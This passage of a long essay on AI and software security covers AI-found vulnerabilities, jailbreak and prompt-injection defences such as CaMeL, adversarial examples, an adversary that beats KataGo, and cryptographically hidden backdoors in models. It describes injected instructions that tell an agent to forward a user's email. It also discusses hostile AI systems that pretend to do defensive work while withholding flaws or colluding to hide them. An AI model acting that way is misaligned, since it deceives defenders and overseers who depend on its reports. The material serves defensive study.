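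The first argument is not very strong, because flaws that neither the model nor the researchers could find wouldn't have appeared in the results. The second is better, but it depends on code staying simple enough for people to understand, a condition Mozilla puts in a footnote. Programmers are using more AI, and if code becomes too complicated for people to understand, its flaws may become more complicated at least as fast as the tools improve. A company that wants to find every flaw in its code therefore has to keep that code simple enough for people to read, even if AI writes most of it.

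Anthropic gave other organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to find flaws in important software before attackers could use similar models. Chauvin says the model found thousands of vulnerabilities that earlier models hadn't, partly because nobody had searched most of that software this way.

In the overlap model, finding a flaw helps the defender only if they fix it. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports figures from Anthropic, apparently for the same project. Developers had patched 75 of the 530 issues reported to them, or 14%, and a typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch. If a defender finds 900 of 1,000 flaws but has fixed only 14% of those, 874 are still open. An attacker who independently finds half of the 1,000 can use about 437 of them. If the defender had fixed all 900 immediately, even an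 attacker who found 90% of the 1,000 could use only about 90.

Other models soon found flaws on a similar scale. Futurum Group says OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws that let an ordinary program gain kernel privileges. Schneier says in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the gain for defenders is permanent, because attackers can never use the 271 Firefox flaws again once they are fixed. That's true of up-to-date copies of Firefox, but old copies keep the flaws, and many other systems never get patches.

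### Estimating how many flaws are left

A defender can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by searching twice. Suppose the first search finds 100 flaws. The defender fixes them, and an equally thorough second search finds 40 more. The second search found 40% as many, so about 40% of the flaws must have survived the first search and about 60% were found. The original total was therefore about 100 / 0.6 = 167. Removing the 140 found in the two searches leaves about 27.

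If the searches find *a* and then *b*, the estimate of the original number is

*N* = *a*² / (*a* − *b*).

A third search should then find 60% of the remaining 27, or about 16. If it finds many more, the estimate is wrong.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a program has 100 easy flaws, which a search finds 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it finds 10% of the time. The first search finds 90 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. The second finds 9 of each. With these totals of 100 and 18, the formula gives an estimate of 122 original flaws, which would leave only four. In fact 82 are left, 81 of them hard.

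The defender's real risk then depends on the attacker's tool. An attacker with the same tool will also miss most of the 82, but one with a better tool may find them quickly. Firefox is an extreme example of how a stronger tool can invalidate the estimate. Putting 22 and 271 into the formula gives an impossible result, about −2, because the second search was far more thorough than the first.

When a tool finds fewer and fewer flaws in a program, it is running out of flaws it can detect. This can help a defender decide when to stop using that tool, but the next tool may still find more. The defender should repeat the search whenever a much better model becomes available, and record which model produced each estimate.

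### If the bigger budget wins

Security could instead become a contest of computing budgets, in which whoever spends more on searching finds the flaws the other side missed. Which side this favours depends on how the number of flaws found grows with spending.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each $10,000 of searching finds half of those that remain. After $100,000 there is about one left, and an attacker with ten times the budget can find at most that one. Now suppose instead that every tenfold increase in spending finds another 100 flaws, without limit. An attacker who spends ten times as much as the defender will always find about 100 flaws that the defender missed, so the defender would have to keep up with the richest attacker's spending indefinitely.

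The evidence doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Chauvin's guess of 70% to 80% suggests that flaws run out. But Anthropic used repeated prompting to get its AES result, which suggests that a single search is a poor test, though most software flaws are much simpler than the AES problem.

The defender has one advantage in such a contest. When a company pays to search its program for flaws, the fixes protect everybody who installs them, so many users can share the cost. Rival attackers often keep their finds to themselves and repeat each other's work. The defender's advantage helps widely used programs such as Firefox, but it does little for software that a single hospital commissioned ten years ago and may have no budget to search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations in roughly this position.

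Attackers will have good tools too. Schneier notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable to Mythos Preview, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He thinks the near future will be more dangerous because finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it, but he expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run.

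Chauvin worries that AI could end the shortage of skilled attackers, which has protected many potential victims until now. In 2025 there were about 4,000 vulnerabilities with the highest severity rating, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. He attributes most of the difference to attackers' lack of time. If AI writes the exploits, small organisations that were not worth a skilled attacker's time become worth attacking.

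The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its model is built around the attacker's usual advantage of needing only one way in. Each attack path is a series of steps that must all work, and a breach happens if any path succeeds.

A defender gains far more from a measure that affects many attack paths at once, such as moving to a memory-safe language, than from closing paths one at a time. Suppose there are 100 independent paths of three steps, and each step works 10% of the time. Each path then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If AI doubles the number of paths, that chance rises to 18%. If the defender instead halves the chance of every step on the original 100 paths, it falls to 1.2%. Real paths share many steps, so the exact figures would differ.

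### If new code adds flaws faster than people remove them

The overlap model treats the program as finished, but most programs keep changing. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year, and each year's searches remove half of the flaws present. The number left at the end of each year settles at 100, because 100 old flaws and 100 new ones make 200, and the searches remove half.

If AI tools triple the amount of new code without improving its quality, programmers add 300 flaws a year and the number left rises to 300. To bring it back to 100, the searches would have to remove 75% of the flaws each year. In this model, the number of flaws never reaches zero and settles at a level that depends on how fast people add them and how well they search for them.

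Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a form of conflict in which more spending by both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender has no fixed border to wall off. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90% of the time. One missile in 100 gets through. If the attacker fires 1,000 missiles, ten hit the ship, and if both sides launch ten times as many, 100 do. Software would be similar if the amount of code grew as fast as the effort people put into searching it for flaws.

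The best answer is to search for flaws before release. If a model finds 90% of the flaws in new code before anybody uses it, attackers can exploit only 30 of the 300 new flaws each year. Chauvin expects this to become normal, and Schneier thinks that models will also write more secure code. Both forecasts are uncertain, but they are more plausible for companies that can afford good tools.

The number of patches won't show who is right. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the table above implies for all of 2024, which could mean that Android is getting worse or that people are clearing out old flaws faster. A better measure is how many serious flaws the same tool, kept unchanged, finds per million lines of newly released code. If this number falls over several years, new code is getting safer.

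### When the defender can't trust the searcher

The objection that most worries AI safety researchers is about the model that searches for flaws. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies build systems far more capable than people and fail to control them, with catastrophic results. Buterin replied in July that society should strengthen its defences rather than hunt down potential attackers. He argued that defences against hacking, disease and manipulation could improve enough to make such an outcome much less likely.

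Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that armour is better where it's possible, but denied that it's always possible. He gave the example of murder, which society deals with by catching murderers because dressing everyone in body armour wouldn't work. He also argued that secure computers wouldn't be enough. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots from the world's largest economies.

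His other argument bears more directly on the search for flaws. In the scenario, the most capable AI systems are hostile and their owners have bought or beaten their rivals, so nobody else can build good enough defences. The hostile systems can appear to do useful defensive work while neglecting whatever would stop them. Tom Davidson, another researcher, answered that a company could ask human experts to list promising defences and become suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant.

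This objection doesn't apply to every use of AI in defence. When a model reports a flaw, it can supply an input that triggers the flaw, and anyone can check by running the program on that input. But if a model reports no flaws, nobody can tell whether the program is sound, the model missed a flaw, or the model withheld one. Using several models from different developers helps, unless the models miss the same flaws or cooperate to hide them.

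Memory-safe languages and machine-checked proofs depend less on the honesty of whoever wrote the code. Rust's compiler applies the same rules whether the code came from an honest programmer or a hostile model, so the code's owner has to worry mainly about the parts marked unsafe and the compiler itself. The less a defender trusts the model, the more reason there is to have it rewrite code in a form that a simple program can check, rather than rely on its report that no flaws remain.

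## Making AI models hard to exploit

A model that searches for flaws is itself software that attackers can exploit, and safe languages and proofs about code do little to prevent this. A learned model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, rather than numbers a programmer chose to meet a specification. So a program verified to do all the arithmetic correctly could still mistake a panda for a gibbon.

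Nobody has found a durable defence for learned models in general. Defenders can prove that a model's answer won't change if a particular input is altered by less than a small, specified amount. They can also design the surrounding system to limit the harm a fooled model can do.

### Small changes that fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* shows a photograph of a panda that a model labels a gibbon, with high confidence, after a small calculated change to the image.

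A toy model shows how such changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of a picture's 150,000 brightness values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and labels the picture "gibbon" if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value with a positive weight by 0.007 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. Nobody would notice these changes, but they raise the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03.

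Real image models are much more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of one can still work out whether to raise or lower each value. Like the thief at the clicking lock, the attacker can tell whether each small step helps.

Goodfellow and Papernot explain that hiding this information by giving out only the final label fails because an attacker can train a substitute model on the labels, and examples that fool the substitute often fool the original too. Some early defences worked mainly by hiding the information in this way, although their designers hadn't intended it. Another approach, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data with the correct labels. Models trained on examples that took little computation to make usually resisted more of the same kind, but examples made with more computation still fooled them.

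Goodfellow and Papernot contrasted this with cryptography, where the defender seems to have the advantage. They wrote in 2017 that nobody knew whether defenders could find a similar advantage in machine learning.

### A goal that nobody can write down

The natural specification for an image model is that an attacker can't change its answer without changing the meaning of the picture. If a person would still call an altered picture a panda, the model should too. Stating this mathematically would require a formula for what a person would call a panda, and people train image models because nobody can write one. Buterin's rule was that verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the program, but here the goal is at least as complicated as the program.

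Researchers usually limit how much an attacker can change an input, instead of requiring that its meaning stay the same. A common rule lets the attacker change each brightness value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255. This rule is easy to state, but it doesn't cover attacks such as putting a sticker on a road sign or photographing an object at an angle. Such limits work even less well for text, where changing one character can turn "pay $100" into "pay $900".

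In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had made all this worse. An attacker can type anything, so no distance limit applies. Developers want the model to avoid harmful answers, but people disagree about which answers are harmful. Automated searches for attacks also work less well on text than on pictures, so defenders can't easily generate the strongest attacks to test or train against.

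Testing has become less reliable too. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters its answers with the same judge could get a perfect score while still letting through any harmful answers the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes earlier tests hard to repeat.

Rando and colleagues point out that even the simple problem of defending against small changes to pictures remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They also report a more hopeful view, that preventing one bad behaviour in every situation may be easier than giving the right answer in every situation. This is plausible for a behaviour that can be stated exactly, such as paying money into an account the user hasn't approved, but much less plausible for a vague one such as "being harmful".

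### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

People attack language models in two main ways. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a *prompt injection*, somebody else hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads for the user. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for AI agents, which can send messages or spend money.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attacks run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power.

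| Kind of defence | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% against all three tested |
| Further training on known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | 71% against one, above 90% against three |
| A hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb | 76% against one, rising to 95% when the attacker knew the design |

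One of the trained defences let through only 2% of a fixed list of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. The defence in the last row violated Kerckhoffs's principle by relying partly on the attacker not knowing how it worked, and it did worse once the attacker knew.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the competitors together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. People may therefore still break a defence that survives automated testing.

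These attackers had many attempts and often got detailed feedback, so a real attacker who loses access after a few failures might do worse. But Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They note that a defence that a cluster of computers can break in a day is far less secure than a cipher. If the text that breaks it also works against other users, each additional target takes almost no effort, as with an ordinary software exploit. Detectors can still stop careless attackers and are easy to install.

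### Proving that small changes don't matter

*Certified robustness* is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a model's output. The best-known method for large image models is *randomised smoothing*:

1. Make thousands of copies of the picture and add different random noise to each.
2. Run the ordinary model on every copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.
4. Use the share of copies with that label to calculate how far an attacker would have to move the picture to change the answer.

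Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the formula for that distance in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability of the most common label and *p*₂ is that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each brightness value.

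Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the model labels a noisy copy "panda" with probability 0.9. The runner-up label then has a probability of at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change smaller than that can alter the smoothed answer.

To see why, we can think of the picture as a point and its noisy copies as a cloud around it. When the attacker moves the picture, the cloud moves with it. The worst case is a flat boundary between "panda" and "gibbon" directly across the attacker's path. If 90% of the cloud is on the panda side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 0.64. Moving the picture that far puts half the cloud on each side. No other boundary with the same probabilities lets the attacker succeed with a smaller move, and nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the model, because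 its boundary could be this flat one.

Within the radius, the guarantee holds however much computing power the attacker has. But the defender has to estimate the probabilities from samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and accepts a 0.1% risk of error for each certificate. With those settings, the defender can establish a probability of 0.9 only if the model classifies at least about 9,100 of the copies as "panda". Even if it classifies all of them as "panda", the largest radius the defender can certify with this much noise is about 1.6.

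A radius of 0.64 is also very small. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly across them, each value moves by less than half of one of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Turning a single black pixel white is a distance of 1.73, which is outside the certificate, and a sticker on a road sign is a much larger change.

Smoothed models have improved considerably within these limits. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it was 49% at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise.

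*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives 77.8% for DensePure, another 2022 method, falling to 54.6% at a radius of 1.5. (The essay divides both distances by 255, which appears to be a mistake.) At the time, the best ordinary models labelled 91% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claim a new record on ImageNet. They found that the diffusion model estimates the noise incorrectly and produces pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on, so they trained the classifier on the worst of these. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger gain on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, where certified accuracy rises from 29% to 81% at a radius of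 3, using a different measure of distance. But this method calculates its certificates on a simplified version of the model, so they depend on how closely that version matches the real one.

### Better than any human at Go, and still easy to beat

Go should favour the defender. The rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, and they search many possible continuations before each move. FAR.AI's researchers chose Go because they expected these programs to be unusually hard to exploit.

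Researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo after training with less than 14% as much computing. The same approach worked against two other leading programs, and researchers at DeepMind exploited a copy of their AlphaZero. Giving KataGo more time to search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions a move.

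Human amateurs easily beat the adversary. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudges, in which stones form a ring. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

Exploitability, the measure used for Cepheus, makes the difference between skill and security precise. If the players take turns to go first, a perfect player wins at least half of its games against anyone. KataGo won 3% against the adversary, so it falls short of perfect play by at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. This is a lower bound because Go is far too large for anyone to compute the best possible opponent. A trained adversary can prove that a program is exploitable, but if training fails to produce one, the program may still be exploitable.

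KataGo can be both very strong and very weak because of how it was trained. It learned by playing against copies of itself, which rarely produced the positions that the adversary aims for. This practice made it very good in the situations that good players create, but an attacker can create different ones.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

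| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the known attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Training through repeated rounds against new adversaries | 81% |
| Using a different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks. But most of the new attacks still used ring-shaped groups, so KataGo had learned to handle particular examples and not ring-shaped groups in general. This is the same patching cycle, and it happened in Go, which has simple rules and an exact definition of winning, while most uses of AI have neither.

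In a 2023 essay, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. These were subjective guesses, and "solved" meant only that attackers couldn't cause a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about methods that stay safe even if some of the models involved can be exploited.

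### Guarantees that don't depend on the model

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies that idea to prompt injection. It assumes that hidden instructions will sometimes fool a model, and limits what can happen when they do.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

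1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but nothing from the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program.
3. A *quarantined* model, which can't use any tools, reads the channel and returns an address.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks where the data came from and who may see it, and applies the owner's security policies.

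Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward all the user's email. The message may completely fool the quarantined model, but the model can only return a value where Bob's address should go. The program has no step that forwards email, and nothing in the channel can add one. The helicopter's engineers contained the hacked camera in much the same way.

The attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob. Step 4 guards against this with a policy that can refuse to send anything to an address from an untrusted source, or ask the user first.

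In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging jobs, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later results suggest that this gap depends heavily on CaMeL's security policies. For *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. It completed 67% and 71% of them with the policies off, but only 37.5% with them on.

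Five attacks succeeded in the 622 completed runs with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on. In these tests, separating the models therefore provided most of the security, while the policies caused most of the loss. These results might not hold against stronger attackers, because in two-thirds of the task-attack combinations the attacker wanted an action that no sensible plan for the task would include.

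CaMeL reduces task completion less with better models, since the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models.

### What the separation leaves open

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when several work together. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for a list of job applicants, then asks a messaging agent to send a summary to Julie. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator keeps to its plan, but it includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent trusts the whole request, so it also emails the list to the attacker.

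Each agent followed its rules, as both sides did in the attack on Wi-Fi, but nobody had checked that one agent's output was safe to use as another's instructions. The fix is to send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter enforce the separation. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. With the fix, none of the 949 attempts on each model succeeded.

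One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack with no defence. This is weak evidence of its security because the attacks came from a fixed list. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which adapted attacks succeeded against every leading model.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect because their plans need many more branches, for example to handle a pop-up on a web page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for such agents, whose plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. This version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

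It also left open an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. A misleading picture on a web page can't add a step to the agent's plan, but it can make the agent choose the wrong step from those already in the plan. Policies do little to prevent this because "click here" may mean anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL marks a value as secret when the program runs a line that changes it because of secret data, but a line the program skips can also reveal information. For example, if the program skips the line "set *rich* to no" because the account balance is high, the value of *rich* reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL still treats that value as public.

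To rule out such leaks, they designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that untrusted or secret data can't influence protected actions unless the program explicitly allows it. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its best model, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. No system can separate instructions from data when the user asks it to treat the data as instructions. Three other systems had trouble with similar cases.

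A guarantee also applies only to the design that was proved or tested. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, found that a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle did not clearly reduce attacks, though that result is weak evidence about the full system. These systems protect the agent's actions much better than what it tells the user, because none of them stops the quarantined model from giving a false summary of a web page.

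### When hardness protects the attacker

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that cryptography can hide an attack on a model as securely as it hides a message. Suppose a bank pays another company to train a model that decides on loan applications. A dishonest company can plant a *backdoor*, a secret way to get the model to approve any application by changing it slightly.

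In the most general version, an application triggers the backdoor only if its fine details contain a valid digital signature. Ordinary applications almost never contain one, so the model behaves normally in the bank's tests. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that triggers the backdoor.

The bank might notice the signature check if it inspected the model itself. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of neural network, even a bank with the complete network and all the training data couldn't tell a backdoored network from a clean one without solving a problem closely related to learning with errors, on which ML-KEM also relies.

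The roles are therefore reversed. The method is public, but the trainer holds the key and the bank faces the hard problem. Better testing won't help the bank unless somebody breaks the cryptography, so whoever trained a model is part of its trusted computing base.

The stronger proof doesn't cover modern language models, where hiding a backdoor from inspection may be harder. The bank can also protect itself without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding noise to each input, which can mask the tiny changes that trigger it. The smoothing formula holds however the trainer built the underlying model, so a certificate the bank computes itself is still valid. But the certificate covers only small changes, and the noise may make the model less accurate.

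### Proposals for AI with proved safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than an agent's handling of data. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proofs are the only way to control AI more capable than people. They reasoned that people could use such an AI's proofs without trusting the AI. They also proposed hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets certain rules.

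In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The plan has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's output against both.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir that can hold 10 metres of water. In the world model, rain and rivers raise the level by at most 2 metres an hour. The specification is that the level must never exceed 10 metres. When the level is 9 metres, the AI proposes closing the gates for an hour. The verifier calculates that the water could reach 11 metres and rejects the plan, whether the AI made a mistake or an attacker had taken control of it.

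The guarantee fails if a storm raises the level by 4 metres in an hour. CompCert had a similar problem when its description of a processor left out a limit. The outside world is much harder to describe than a processor, which is the critics' main point. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and can't give strong guarantees about physical events. One proposal was to prove that a DNA synthesiser would never make anything dangerous. That would require a model of what any DNA sequence might do inside a human body, and biologists are nowhere near having one.

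Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect, and they allow weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Such guarantees are useful if engineers can test the model against years of measurements, as they can for a reservoir. They are less useful in new situations, because the calculated probability is only as accurate as the model used to produce it. Dickson's objection is strong against a proof that AI will never harm anyone, but much weaker against proofs about dams, power grids or payments.

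Of the three parts, the verifier has advanced the most, because AI models have become much better at writing proofs. World models and specifications still depend on people who understand the subject.

Researchers have made the most progress where the "world" is software. Garby and colleagues' language for agents is one example, and CaMeLoT is another. Nikolaou and colleagues turn an agent's plan into a finite map of everything the program might do, then check every path before the agent acts. For instance, a company's security centre might forbid the agent from disconnecting a computer without approval. If a path breaks that rule, the checker reports the path and the model tries to repair the plan.

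The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan. The rule also covers only whether someone gave approval, and an attacker may still be able to deceive that person.

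## Putting the defence into use and replacing it in time

A durable solution protects only the people who have installed it, and only until somebody breaks it. After finding one, defenders still have to install it on the machines that need it and replace it before it fails, and either job can take decades.

### What sets the speed of adoption

Encrypted messaging shows how much the use of a defence depends on who has to set it up. PGP, a program for encrypting email, came out in 1991. For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar asked 12 people to send signed and encrypted messages with it. After 90 minutes only four had managed it, and three had accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. The cryptography was sound, but users had to create keys, exchange them, and understand which to publish and which to hide. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end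 encryption to its app, and more than a billion people got it by installing updates.

WhatsApp could deploy encryption quickly because one company controlled the software at both ends of every conversation. Email passes between many independent programs, and encryption is no use to a sender whose recipient doesn't have it, so nobody gains much by adopting it first.

Users also delay updates that could disrupt their work. An untested patch may stop a hospital's scanner from working, which is a more immediate problem than a possible attack. Some equipment can't be updated because its maker has closed or the old method is built into a chip.

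The last few unpatched machines matter because an attacker may need only one way in. A company that patches 99% of its 500 computers still has five that are unpatched.

### How long known flaws stay open

In November 2026 Bloomberg's editorial board argued that AI was giving defenders at least a temporary advantage. The editorial, which the Times Leader reprinted, says hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the vulnerabilities found and companies had fully fixed only 26% of those known to be exploited. These percentages come from separate studies and measure different things. The editorial also says many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

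The 0.2% comes from Google's threat intelligence group, which saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. That rise lowers the percentage even if attackers exploit just as many vulnerabilities. The group recorded more exploitation too, with 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months compared with 127 in all of 2025. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* quotes Google's warning that a single campaign can swing such small monthly counts.

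Other counts are higher. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that time. Of those 495, 148 had been public for more than a year. Many of the flaws disclosed in 2026 may therefore still become useful to attackers, so a defender can't assume the other 99.8% are harmless.

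The 26% comes from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* describes. Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to use. The security company Qualys contributed data to the study, and the last row of this table comes from Abbasi (2026), *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

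| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix one fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws that the median organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Copies of listed flaws still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

A flaw doesn't count as "fully fixed" if even one computer is missed, so organisations could fix 65% of the individual copies within four weeks and still fully fix only 26% of the flaws. Verizon's data ends in October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so the large number of AI discoveries in 2026 can't explain the decline.

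Abbasi blames the number of copies to fix, which grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years while the median time from detecting a copy to closing it stayed at nine days. He concludes that patching by hand has reached its limit. Qualys sells the automation he recommends, and some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but the figures suggest that organisations are falling behind even though they work as fast as before.

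Attackers can be much faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*, several groups exploited the React2Shell flaw within 48 hours of its disclosure in December 2025. This was faster than usual, as VulnCheck gives a median of 80 days from publication to known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. But a defender who takes 43 days is too late for the fast attacks, and nobody knows in advance which flaws will attract them.

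### Finding flaws has become cheaper than fixing them

Several papers from 2026 argue that the main constraint on defenders has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the cost of a repaired flaw into the costs of identifying possible flaws, checking them, preparing a fix, and getting the software's maintainers to review and release it.

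Cheaper searching helps less than one might expect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model finds 1,000 suspected flaws for $4,000, and 200 of them are real. A person paid $100 an hour needs one hour to check each suspected flaw and eight hours to repair each real one. Checking costs $100,000 and repairs cost $160,000, so the total cost per repaired flaw is $1,320. If the model were free, it would still be $1,300.

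Automated checking saves much more. The Times Leader editorial says a Microsoft tool verified suspected flaws in Linux for an average of $3.60 each. At that price, the cost of a repaired flaw in the example falls to $838, and 95% of that is for repair work.

This problem is worst for open-source projects because their maintainers are often volunteers, who can't read reports nearly as fast as a model can send them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says backlogs forced the makers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty to close their reward programmes.

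*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, a team that can repair 100 flaws a month and receives 90, at random times, takes about three days on average to clear each one. If it receives 99, the average rises to a month. If it receives 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month. In the paper's own model the outcome is worse, because an overloaded team also becomes less good at deciding which flaws to repair first. Memory-safe languages and other ways of removing a whole class of flaw are especially valuable because they reduce the number of flaws that join the queue.

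The evidence that repairs have slowed is mixed. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that could not use Anthropic's models. The Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

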